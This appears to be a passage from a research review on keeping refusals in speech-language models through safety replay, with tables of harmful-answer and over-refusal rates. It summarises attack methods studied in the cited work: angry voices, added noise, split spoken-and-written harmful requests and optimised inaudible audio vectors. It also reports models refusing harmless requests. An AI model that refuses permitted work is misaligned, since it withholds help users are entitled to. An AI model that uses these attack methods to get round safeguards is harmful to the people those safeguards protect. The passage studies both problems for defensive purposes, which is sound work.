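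In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten released models the 520 AdvBench requests as both text and speech. They counted answers without a typical refusal phrase, and separately had GPT-4o judge which answers were harmful. The table gives percentages for six of the models, with the spoken requests in a neutral voice.

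| Model | No refusal phrase, text | No refusal phrase, speech | Harmful, text | Harmful, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.92 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.69 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.96 | 6.92 | 2.31 | 1.54 |
| SpeechGPT | 8.85 | 34.62 | 19.04 | 17.50 |
| SALMONN 7B | 19.81 | 82.69 | 23.65 | 34.23 |
| SALMONN 13B | 30.38 | 79.62 | 48.46 | 72.88 |

Nine of the ten models used refusal phrases less often for spoken requests than for text, but only five gave more harmful answers. A model that misunderstands a spoken request, or just transcribes it, neither refuses nor helps, so counting refusal phrases alone would exaggerate the danger of speech. The two SALMONN models gave many harmful answers in both speech and text, so poor transfer to speech cannot be their only problem.

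Newer models seem to carry plain refusals over to speech fairly well. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model variants, including Qwen3-Omni and Kimi-Audio, and found little loss when openly harmful requests moved from text to speech. Gemini 3 Pro's refusal rate even rose, from 82.5% on English text to 92.1% on clean audio.

In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap using human recordings in five languages. The open models generally gave more unsafe or controversial answers to speech than to text. The test also included stereotypes, which rarely draw a plain refusal, and paired each recording with a written follow-up question, so the requests were not purely spoken. Adding silence or background noise to a written request also made most of the open models less safe, so a text-only safety test may miss failures that appear when any audio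 is present.

The speaker's voice can also affect refusals. Feng and colleagues found that MiniCPM-o 2.6, another speech model, gave no refusal phrase for 5.19% of requests in a neutral voice and 23.72% in an angry one. Roh and colleagues used one synthetic voice for every harmful request, so their rates might differ with human speakers.

### From a text backbone to a speech model

Roh and colleagues fine-tuned three models that had already been through large-scale speech training. Their results show what happens when a user adapts a finished speech model, but they do not measure how much refusal behaviour a text backbone loses when it is first trained on speech.

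LLaMA-Omni is a Llama chat model fine-tuned on speech. Foo and Lee excluded it from their study because it refused almost none of their spoken harmful requests. DeSTA2.5-Audio, whose Llama backbone was frozen during training, refused 87% of them. Speech training may have erased LLaMA-Omni's refusals, but the two models differ in many other ways, and Foo and Lee do not report how LLaMA-Omni responded to the same requests when they were given as text.

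They also don't show what replay would have preserved. To test this directly, researchers would need to train the same chat backbone on speech with and without replay, then give every version, including the original, the same harmful requests as text. They would also need to give the speech-trained versions those requests as audio, spoken in several voices.

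## Replaying safety data

Safety replay mixes examples of safe behaviour into later training. A full set contains harmful requests paired with refusals, harmless requests that sound harmful paired with helpful answers, and ordinary chat. The requests below come from datasets built for speech models in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025).

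| Kind of example | Request | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How do I teach my dog to kill cats? | A refusal |
| Borderline but harmless | How do I teach my dog to befriend cats? | Training advice |
| Ordinary | What is hot cold cognition? | An explanation |

### Why refusals alone are not enough

A model that trains only on the first kind of example can reduce its loss by refusing everything. Even with ordinary chat in the mix, it may still learn to refuse any request that contains a word like "kill". Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) gives the example "How can I kill a python process?", where the user wants to stop a computer program.

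*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) traces over-refusal to harmless cues in the training requests. Harmful requests share much of their wording with harmless ones, and if every training example with that wording ends in a refusal, nothing in the loss trains the model to distinguish them. Borderline examples provide the contrast by pairing similar wording with a helpful answer.

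To measure how much this helps, Yang and colleagues trained three Alibaba audio models on 700 harmful spoken questions and 700 harmless ones. In one version, GPT-4-Turbo made each harmless question by changing one to three words of a harmful one. In the other, the harmless questions were random. The table gives the percentage of harmless test questions that each model refused.

| Model | Before training | Random harmless questions | Matched harmless questions |
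|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 1.1 | 18.1 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.3 | 16.6 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.7 | 8.0 | 6.2 |

Matched questions reduced over-refusal in all three models but did not eliminate it. Harmful answers were also somewhat more common than with random questions. When Qwen-Audio was given a harmful spoken question with a written instruction, it answered harmfully 7.6% of the time after training with matched questions and 2.1% after training with random ones.

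Ordinary examples matter too, because training on refusals can make a model refuse harmless questions. In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaVA, a model for images and text, on a safety dataset in which about two thirds of the conversations were refusals. The share of harmless questions that the 7-billion-parameter version answered in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, fell from 92% to 52%. With 5,000 ordinary examples added, it answered 77%, and attacks through images still almost never worked.

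### Safety data from the model itself

Adding a little safety data to fine-tuning is an older idea. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues in which adding up to 5% safety data was enough to keep a text model safe, while adding more could make it refuse harmless requests.

Because a backbone's own safety data is rarely public, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, use self-generated replay instead. Their experiments use only text models. The method has five steps:

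1. A prompt asks the aligned model to write requests on a chosen safety topic.
2. The same model answers them.
3. Filters remove trivial or garbled requests, near-duplicates and requests that stray from the topic.
4. A guardrail model, which classifies answers as safe or unsafe, flags the unsafe ones. Safe responses replace them.
5. The resulting examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data. Up to half of them are requests that the model had first answered unsafely.

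Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five tasks, including mathematics and medical questions. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on four safety datasets and the accuracy on the tasks, both averaged over the five fine-tuning runs. Only OLMo 2 has public alignment data, so they could test the original examples only on that model.

| Model | Harm, no replay | Harm, original data | Harm, GR-SAP | Accuracy, no replay | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, GR-SAP |
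|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 59.7 | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28 | – | 0.58 | 64.8 | – | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41 | – | 10.70 | 71.7 | – | 71.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54 | – | 13.68 | 60.6 | – | 57.4 |

Every model became less harmful, with almost no loss of accuracy except in Mistral. Mistral's score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, dropped from 82.4% to 73.1%.

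Fang and colleagues conclude that the generated data can replace the original. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because OLMo 2 gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time even without replay, which left very little damage for either dataset to prevent.

GR-SAP reduced Llama 3's harm mainly by teaching it new refusals, since most of the improvement came from rewriting the unsafe answers. Replaying the model's raw answers resulted in 5.91% harm, barely below the 6.28% without replay. Leaving out the unsafe answers lowered it to 4.99%, and rewriting them instead lowered it to 0.58%.

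Users may not want some of those new refusals. For example, Fang and colleagues treat as unsafe an answer in which Llama 3 offers to help a novelist describe a murder scene in vivid detail. They do not report over-refusal in their main results.

More safety data was not always better. When the share of safety data rose from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on one dataset rose from 0.86% to 8.07% after training on mathematics. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra data blurred the boundary between safe and unsafe. Unsafe answers made up less than a tenth of the generated data, so it is also possible that the rewritten examples ran out and easier ones diluted them.

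Adding publicly available safety data to training can make a model less safe. Mixing in the BeaverTails dataset raised Llama 3's harm from 6.28% to 31.60%, while another dataset, Aegis, lowered it to 3.62%. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in speech models, even though they used only the part of BeaverTails labelled safe. After training on spoken versions of its questions paired with the full answers, Qwen2-Audio answered 36.1% of harmful written requests, up from 10.9%.

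### Dark Experience Replay

Alssum and colleagues treat the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting and compare continual-learning methods, again on text models. They first trained Llama 2 7B on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 borderline harmless requests with helpful answers. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics, sentiment classification or code. The table gives the average harmful-response rate on three safety tests.

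| Method | How it protects old behaviour | Maths | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| Dark Experience Replay | Matches stored outputs on safety examples | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Refresh Learning | Replays refusals, with a short unlearning step before each update | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that conflicts with stored safety examples | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
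| Learning without Forgetting | Keeps hidden states on the new data close to the old model's | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| MagMax | Merges weights after training | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | Penalises changes to important weights | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |

Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores the safety-trained model's logits for each safety example. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. If *f*_θ(*x*) are the current model's logits for a stored example *x* in the collection *B*, and *z* are the stored ones, the loss is

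$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DER}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{new}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim B}\big[\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2\big]$$

The first term teaches the new task, and *λ* sets the weight on the old behaviour. For example, suppose the answer to a harmful request can begin only with "I", as in "I can't help with that", or with "Sure". The stored logits are 5 and 1, which makes "I" 98% likely. After some fine-tuning, the model's logits are 3 and 4, and "I" is only 27% likely. The squared error is (3 − 5)² + (4 − 1)² = 13, so training pushes both logits back towards their stored values.

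DER's squared error on logits is close to the KL loss for general text replay, but slightly stricter. Logits of 7 and 3 give the same probabilities as logits of 5 and 1, so the KL loss between them is zero, while the squared error is 8.

Refresh Learning led to even fewer harmful answers than DER, but its sentiment accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 94.4% for DER and 95.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues prefer DER partly because its harmful-response rate was between 1.7% and 5.9% when a tenth of the new data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers, compared with 6.8% to 16.6% for A-GEM. That advantage matters more to a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data than to a developer who has checked the speech data.

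DER also worked with few safety examples. For 5,000 examples of the partly harmful maths data, the rate was 3.5% with 50 safety examples and 2.3% with 250.

In these tests with partly harmful data, the model trained on maths with DER refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison does not include the safety-trained model's refusal rate before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether DER added refusals or preserved existing ones.

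### Matching old outputs or teaching refusals

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) compare two ways of replaying the same stored requests. The model either trains on written refusals and helpful answers with the usual next-token loss, or learns to match the original model's logits, as in DER. They fine-tuned two text models on code, then German summaries, then science questions. Each stage mixed 5,000 task examples with 350 refusals and 150 helpful answers to harmless requests.

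The table gives the harmful-response rate on 240 HarmBench requests and the share of harmless requests refused on two tests. All figures are averages over three task orders.

| Model | Training | Harm | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| Mistral 7B | No replay | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Written answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
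| Mistral 7B | Stored logits (DER) | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Before fine-tuning | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | No replay | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Written answers | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stored logits (DER) | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

DER kept each model close to where it started. Llama 3 still refused harmful requests, but it also still refused most of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. Mistral was unsafe to begin with and stayed unsafe. Alssum and colleagues got much lower rates of unsafe responses with DER because they had first given the model thorough safety training.

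Replaying written answers made both models much safer than the originals, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. The choice of harmless training examples may have contributed to these refusals. The harmful requests in the mix were direct, while the harmless ones imitated the style of jailbreak attempts, so a model could partly learn to refuse blunt questions and answer elaborate ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test this.

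Experiments on Mistral also tried equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, using both signals and two task orders. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 and 15 points, while harm rose by about 6 points and 1 point. Scores on the three new tasks hardly differed between methods and did not reflect the over-refusal.

The experiment gives another reason not to judge a model's safety by its internal refusal direction. On Mistral, written answers changed that direction considerably (its cosine similarity to the original was 0.72, where 1 means no change) and DER barely changed it (0.98), yet written answers produced by far the safer model.

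### Whether written refusals protect the speech channel

A speech model first learns refusals from text. Roh and colleagues argue that this inherited behaviour is fragile because no spoken safety examples have reinforced it. But if refusals transfer from text to speech at all, more written safety data might strengthen them in both.

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SEA*, ran the closest test. They trained Qwen2-Audio on 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless text examples, with either SFT or DPO. For comparison, they moved the harmful part of each request into artificial audio. To make this audio, they took the encoder's output for silence and adjusted those vectors until the frozen model described them as containing the harmful activity or product. The adjusted vectors reach the backbone by the same route as speech, though a person could not hear them.

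The table gives harmful-response rates in per cent, except in the last column, which gives a speech-chat score out of 10. In a split request, the harmful phrase is spoken and a harmless-looking written instruction refers to it.

| Training | Written request | Spoken request | Split request | Split request after noise | Speech chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 7.7 | 24.1 | 34.3 | 5.47 |
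| Text, SFT | 5.1 | 4.8 | 21.4 | 16.5 | 5.58 |
| Artificial audio, SFT | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 4.87 |
| Text, DPO | 6.6 | 4.9 | 18.9 | 35.6 | 5.58 |
| Artificial audio, DPO | 7.7 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.57 |

Text SFT on refusals cut harmful answers by about two thirds for written requests, but only by 37% for spoken ones and 11% for split ones. Artificial audio worked much better on split requests, perhaps because its training examples have the same structure. It made the model worse at ordinary spoken chat when used with SFT, but not with DPO.

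These results don't include over-refusal rates, so some of the gain may come from models refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The experiment also repairs an already trained speech model rather than a backbone that is still learning speech.

Studies of image models disagree about how far safety training on text carries over to images. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that training the language model on text to stop giving harmful answers also protected it against attacks through images. A text dataset covering many kinds of harm worked better than a narrower one with images. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) reports that attacks using harmful images that matched the training text succeeded only 0.4% of the time, but describes the protection as often shallow.

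The disagreement may come partly from where the harm appears. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which text training failed when only the picture was harmful, as in a request to make "a product" next to an image of a bomb. Their split requests are the audio version of this. Most spoken requests contain the whole sentence, so they are an easier case.

Wang and colleagues suggest that after image training, a model can still recognize harmful requests but has learned to comply whenever a request includes an image. They trained LLaVA on 5,000 ordinary examples and 2,000 refusals of harmless questions about medical images. The attack success rate on one image benchmark fell from 96.4% to 5.6%, although none of the training requests were harmful. Speech training could similarly teach a model to comply whenever a request is spoken.

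But when Wang and colleagues mixed such refusals into LLaVA's full image training at shares of 2% and 5%, about 60% of the attacks still worked. The earlier recipe also made the model refuse more than a tenth of the harmless requests in one image dataset.

### Safety data as speech

Yang and colleagues show that refusals learned from spoken questions can also carry over to written ones. They trained on spoken questions with written instructions such as "Answer the question in the audio", then tested the models on harmful requests in writing alone and in speech alone. One method trained the model only on the first word of the answer. Another moved the hidden states of harmful questions towards those of refused ones, and the hidden states of harmless questions away from them. Both methods used the matched pairs.

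| Model | Training | Harm, written | Harm, spoken | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | None | 10.9 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | First word | 1.4 | 1.3 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Hidden states | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 13.1 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | First word | 2.6 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Hidden states | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Spoken safety data made the models safer in both channels, and the hidden-state method did so with little over-refusal. Yang and colleagues did not train on text versions of the same questions, so the results do not show whether the data had to be spoken.

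Microsoft trained Phi-4-Multimodal on its written safety datasets and on versions converted to speech. In the company's own tests, harmful answers averaged 4% for text and 3.25% for speech. Given text prompts, the model refused 26.4% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 20.8% for the text-only Phi-4-Mini. Microsoft reported no over-refusal score for speech and no result for a version trained without spoken safety data. Unlike Microsoft's tests, *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found speech somewhat worse than text, with more toxic answers to audio. Whether text or speech appears safer may therefore depend on the test as much as on the training.

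There is even less evidence from speech models trained with general text replay. The nearest case is the distilled Qwen2.5-Omni, whose refusals of written requests barely changed. *VoiceBench* (2024) could provide more evidence, because its AdvBench part counts refusal phrases in answers to both written and spoken requests.

### The experiment that is missing

A direct test of safety replay needs four versions of the same speech training. The table shows the closest results from the Qwen2-Audio studies by Lu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, given as harmful-response rates before and after safety training. A dash marks a result missing from both studies.

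| Added to the speech data | Harm, text | Harm, speech | Over-refusal, text | Over-refusal, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | – |
| General text | – | – | – | – |
| General text and written safety data | 14.7 → 5.1 | 7.7 → 4.8 | – | – |
| General text and spoken safety data | 10.9 → 1.4 | 6.2 → 1.3 | – | – |

The last two rows are not comparable because the studies used different training data, methods and test requests. Yang and colleagues also report a single over-refusal score instead of one for each channel.

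In the full experiment, the written and spoken safety sets should contain the same requests and answers, including borderline but harmless requests. They should replace part of the general text, so that every mixture with replay has the same number of added examples. A fifth mixture could contain safety data in both forms.

In speech tests, researchers should check that the model can transcribe each harmful request, so that they don't mistake a misunderstanding for safe behavior. Over-refusal is harder to measure in speech than in text. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for over-refusal in speech, includes a recording whose words sound harmful until the background noise reveals an emergency response. A written version of that request would leave out the noise that shows it is harmless.

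If replaying general text alone preserved refusals in both text and speech, adding safety examples might only make the model refuse harmless requests more often. If replaying written safety data restored refusals in text but not in speech, developers would also need spoken safety examples.

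## What replay costs in speech skill and computing

If a developer fixes the length of a training run, each text example, whether chat or a refusal, displaces a speech example. If the developer keeps all the speech and adds text on top, the run needs more computing. The model can still end up worse at speech, because text and speech can push the same weights in different directions.

VoiceTextBlender ran for 100,000 steps with text in about 15% of the batches, so it trained on roughly 21.8 million speech examples instead of the 25.6 million that a speech-only run of the same length would have covered. Its word error rate barely changed, so the lost speech examples and any conflict between text and speech training together did very little harm to speech recognition. Covering all 25.6 million speech examples with the same mix would have taken about 118,000 steps.

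### How text and speech compete for a weight

Suppose a model has a single weight *x*. The speech loss is (*x* − 1)², which is lowest at *x* = 1, and the text loss is 4*x*², which is lowest at *x* = 0. With a weight *w* on text, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = (1-w)(x-1)^2 + 4wx^2$$

Setting the slope to zero gives the best value of *x*:

$$2(1-w)(x-1) + 8wx = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{1-w}{1+3w}$$

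| Text weight *w* | Best *x* | Speech loss | Text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

A text weight of 0.2 removes three quarters of the text loss and adds 0.25 to the speech loss. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.5 adds another 0.39 to the speech loss but removes only 0.84 from the text loss. In this example, a small text weight therefore gives the largest reduction in text loss for each unit of added speech loss.

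A large network can often do better, because it has many weights and text does not use all of them. If the speech loss gains a second weight *z* and becomes (*x* + *z* − 1)², while the text loss stays the same, then *x* = 0 and *z* = 1 bring both losses to zero, however heavily the text loss is weighted. An adapter that only audio passes through can serve as *z*. Shared layers can do something similar by responding differently to audio and text. The two losses still conflict where both kinds of data need the same weights to do different things, or where the network runs out of capacity.

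*MoST* (Lou, Yang and You, 2026) builds this separation into a speech language model. The model's layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts. Half of them process only text tokens, half process only audio tokens, and a shared part processes both. Among models started from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama, this design beat ordinary expert routing by between 7.3% (speech recognition) and 21.8% (spoken question answering). Those tests all involved speech, so they do not show whether separate experts also protect written answers.

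Using a larger model seems to help too. *UniAudio 2.0* (2026) reports that its 1-billion-parameter version did much worse than its 3-billion-parameter version on several benchmarks, and attributes this to the capacity needed for many tasks. But larger models do better at most things, so this is only weak evidence about conflict between text and speech.

### Text in speech-heavy pretraining

The most direct measurement of the trade-off comes from pretraining. In *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models with Interleaved Semantic, Acoustic, and Text*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) developed SODA, a family of models that read and write audio as discrete tokens, 100 per second. To choose a data mixture, they trained models with 150 million parameters from random weights on 10 billion tokens each, varying the share of web text from 0% to 50%. The rest of the data was YouTube speech and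 its transcripts.

Text loss fell sharply as text rose to 2.5% of the tokens, and kept falling as the share increased. Audio loss stayed level up to 5% text and rose beyond that. These models had no earlier chat training to forget and were learning new knowledge from the text, so the 5% threshold is weak evidence of how much text would protect an existing backbone.

The token budget was fixed, so more text also meant less speech. A formula that Manakul and colleagues fitted to 64 other runs helps to estimate how much that alone should matter. It predicts the loss from the number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

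$$L = 3.169 + \frac{215{,}886}{N^{0.684}} + \frac{4{,}750}{D^{0.439}}$$

The last term is 0.194 for 10 billion tokens, 0.198 for 9.5 billion (the speech left at 5% text), and 0.262 for 5 billion. Removing 5% of the speech should therefore raise the loss by about 0.004, which would be hard to see, while removing half should raise it by about 0.07. This estimate is rough because the formula counts all tokens and comes from mixtures with 5% text. But it suggests that audio loss stayed level at first partly because so little speech had been removed from the training data.

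An increase of more than 0.07 at 50% text would suggest conflict. For a model this small, the middle term is 0.55, nearly three times the data term, so limited capacity could plausibly cause conflict. A run with 10 billion speech tokens and 10 billion text tokens would distinguish displacement from conflict, but it would take twice as much computing.

The same models got worse at transcription and speech synthesis when trained with more than 5% text. Scores barely changed on sWUGGY (telling spoken words from invented ones), sBLIMP (spoken grammar) and Salmon (noticing when the voice or background changes partway through a recording).

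The flat scores are only limited evidence that replay does no harm, because neither test could reveal much damage. Models of this size score close to the 50% guessing rate on sBLIMP, and Salmon stayed near 70% even when SODA grew from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Transcription was already poor, with a word error rate of 54% for a model of the same size trained on 10 billion tokens of the YouTube data alone. The largest SODA model, trained with 5% text, later reached 5.0%.

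Adding text also lowered sWUGGY scores less than adding acoustic detail did. In a separate comparison of 1.7-billion-parameter models with a fixed computing budget, adding tokens for acoustic detail lowered the score from 72.1% to 59.0%. Adding transcripts as well lowered it only slightly further, to 58.1%, and let the model transcribe and synthesise speech.

Starting from a text backbone may have its own drawbacks. Manakul and colleagues trained SODA models both from random weights and from Qwen3 text models, on 500 billion tokens with the same data recipe.

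| Model | Starting point | Transcription WER | Synthesis WER | Written HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | Random weights | 10.2 | 7.6 | 35.8 |
| 600 million parameters | Qwen3 | 14.6 | 6.6 | 36.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Random weights | 7.0 | 6.9 | 44.5 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Qwen3 | 17.3 | 6.8 | 47.1 |

The models that started from Qwen3 kept an advantage in text but made many more transcription errors. Manakul and colleagues suggest that the text backbone interfered with learning to map audio to text. Training from Qwen3 was also unstable, though they note that other settings might have stabilised it. They ran each version only once. A text backbone does not rule out good transcription, since Audex has one and makes few errors, but Audex receives sound through an encoder that had already been trained separately.

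### Why more text sometimes helps speech

*BuzzASR* also found that too much text hurts. It adapted the speech recogniser Whisper to one language at a time, using at most 100 hours of speech, and gave Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the transcript, a new vocabulary for each language. Text-only batches then taught the decoder the new tokens and the language's grammar. Unlike replay, this text was not meant to preserve conversation or refusals, because Whisper is not a chat model.

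In trials on a subset of the languages, the developers compared transcription shares of 10%, 20% and 50%, with text making up the rest. Recognition improved as the transcription share rose. Five times as much text brought little or no improvement. The main part of the paper calls these figures text shares, but the appendix reporting the experiment defines them as transcription shares. The developers tested no transcription share above 50%, so an even smaller share of text might have worked better.

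*Text-Utilization for Encoder-dominated Speech Recognition Models* (2026) reports the opposite, with the lowest word error rate at the highest text ratio tested. The difference may come from which weights the text could train. BuzzASR's developers froze the encoder during text batches and fed the decoder random vectors in place of sound. In the *Text-Utilization* project, a small network stretched the text into a sequence resembling encoded speech, so the text could also train part of the encoder. When that project trained only the decoder on text, its results were mostly negative too.

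Text can also help with a speech task that requires more than transcription. *NAVER LABS Europe Submission to the Instruction-following Track* (2025) describes a model that transcribes, translates and answers questions about speech. Adding text tasks to its speech training had little effect on transcription but substantially improved translation into Italian. Translation requires the model to write good Italian, which it can learn without audio.

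Spoken question answering depends on text even more. Hsiao and colleagues' model answered far more spoken questions correctly when trained with replay than without it, although the replay included earlier speech data. Audex's score on spoken reasoning questions also rose slightly during reinforcement learning on text alone.

*Latent Speech-Text Transformer* compares models trained from scratch for a fixed number of steps. Raising text from 50% to 67% of the tokens removed a third of the speech tokens, but the baseline's score on spoken HellaSwag only fell from 37.0% to 36.8%, which is within the normal variation between runs. The new design's score changed just as little. Both models could learn the everyday reasoning that HellaSwag tests from either text or speech.

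Whether replay helps or hurts a speech test score depends on what the test requires. Transcription has to be learned from examples that pair sound with words, which ordinary text doesn't provide. Answering a spoken trivia question also requires knowing a fact, which the model can learn from text. The amount of speech data matters too. Losing 15% of a large speech collection can be harmless, but losing most of the training time on a 100-hour collection is harmful.

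### Which speech skills the studies measured

"Speech skill" covers several abilities that replay could affect differently. The table lists the comparisons that come closest to isolating the effect of text.

| Skill | Comparison | Effect of more text |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Peng and colleagues, with and without text | WER 7.83 → 7.90 |
| Recognition | Manakul and colleagues, 0% to 50% text | Worse beyond 5% |
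| Recognition | *BuzzASR*, 50% to 90% text | Worse as text increased |
| Recognition | *Text-Utilization for Encoder-dominated Speech Recognition Models* | Best at the highest text ratio |
| Synthesis | Manakul and colleagues, 0% to 50% text | Worse beyond 5% |
| Speech translation | *NAVER LABS Europe Submission to the Instruction-following Track* | Better into Italian |
| Spoken reasoning | *Latent Speech-Text Transformer*, 50% to 67% text | No clear change |
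| Spoken questions | Hsiao and colleagues, with and without replay | Much better, but with speech replay too |
| Consistency of voice and background | Manakul and colleagues, 0% to 50% text | Barely changed |

Most of the evidence is about speech recognition, with much less about synthesis. Audex's two training runs give limited evidence about sound generation. The single-stage run had a higher text share than the multi-stage run and trained the language model on the generation data once instead of twice. The two models had almost the same error rate in synthesised speech (1.75% and 1.76%), but the single-stage model's AudioCaps distance was worse, at 69.4 against 60.9. Less training on the generation data could explain that gap, even if the extra text did not interfere with sound generation.

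The largest gap in the evidence is on paralinguistic skill, the ability to interpret or express tone, emotion and other features of a voice. Salmon tests whether a model notices a change of speaker, but not whether it recognises sarcasm. VoiceTextBlender scores low on a benchmark that includes emotion, but its training data didn't cover emotion, so the score is little evidence of replay's effect.

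Replayed text contains no tone of voice, so a model trained on it could become less sensitive to how people speak, even while keeping a low word error rate and answering more questions correctly. Researchers could check for this by giving models trained with and without replay the same sentence spoken in several tones of voice.

### The computing bill

Adding text to a fixed amount of speech increases the computing needed for training. If text makes up a fraction *p* of the tokens, the run processes 1/(1 − *p*) times as many tokens as it would with the speech alone.

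| Text share of tokens | Tokens processed, relative to the speech part |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 69% | 3.2 times |
| 88% | 8.3 times |

The 69% row covers only Audex's last supervised stage. Across Audex's three speech stages, Kong and colleagues used about 758 billion text tokens and 501 billion audio-task tokens, a total 2.5 times the number of audio-task tokens alone.

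A common rule, which Manakul and colleagues also use, puts the number of arithmetic operations in training at about six per parameter per token. Audex uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so the text in its last supervised stage took about

$$6 \times (3\times10^{9}) \times (454.5\times10^{9}) \approx 8.2\times10^{21}\ \text{operations}$$

and the audio tasks took about 3.7 × 10²¹. For comparison, the largest SODA model needed 1.3 × 10²² operations in total, or about a week on a large Google TPU system. Audex's text alone would have kept that system busy for four to five days at the same efficiency.

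The rule leaves out the extra computation for attention over long sequences, which adds to the compute needed for text because Audex's text examples are much longer than its audio examples. It also leaves out the audio encoder, which processes sound in 30-second windows and pads the last one, so encoding a short clip takes as much compute as encoding a full window.

The choice of loss also affects how much compute replay takes. A KL loss with the original model running alongside needs a second forward pass for every replayed token. A forward pass is about a third of the compute of training on a token, so each replayed token takes roughly a third more compute if the two models are the same size. Self-generated answers, once generated, take the same compute to train on as any other text.

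At the other extreme, the small text samples that Hsiao and colleagues replayed add almost no computation, so how much computation replay adds depends mainly on how much text a model needs.

Shortening speech sequences frees computing for more of both kinds of data. The model in *Latent Speech-Text Transformer* groups about four speech tokens into one unit before the main network processes them, which let it train on about 24% more data than the baseline with the same computing budget. It scored 45.5% on spoken HellaSwag and 52.2% on the written version, compared with 39.0% and 47.0% for the baseline. When the baseline also trained on the extra data, it scored 40.2% and 49.6%, so most of the spoken gain came from the grouping.

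### Replaying earlier speech data

A model that learns speech in stages can forget speech skills too, so later stages may have to replay earlier speech data alongside the text. Lou and colleagues did both. MoST's first stage was 40% transcription, 40% synthesis and 20% web text, with the text there to prevent forgetting. The second stage taught the model to follow instructions, using this mixture:

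| Data in the second stage | Share | Examples in 10,000 steps of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken instructions | 40% | 512,000 |
| Written instructions | 40% | 512,000 |
| Transcription from the first stage | 10% | 128,000 |
| Synthesis from the first stage | 10% | 128,000 |

Two fifths of the examples taught the new spoken skill, so the stage was 2.5 times as long as the spoken instructions alone required. Another appendix gives a 1:1 ratio of instructions to transcription and synthesis, which would mean 640,000 replayed speech examples instead of 256,000. The paper includes no run without this replay, so it does not show whether either amount was necessary.

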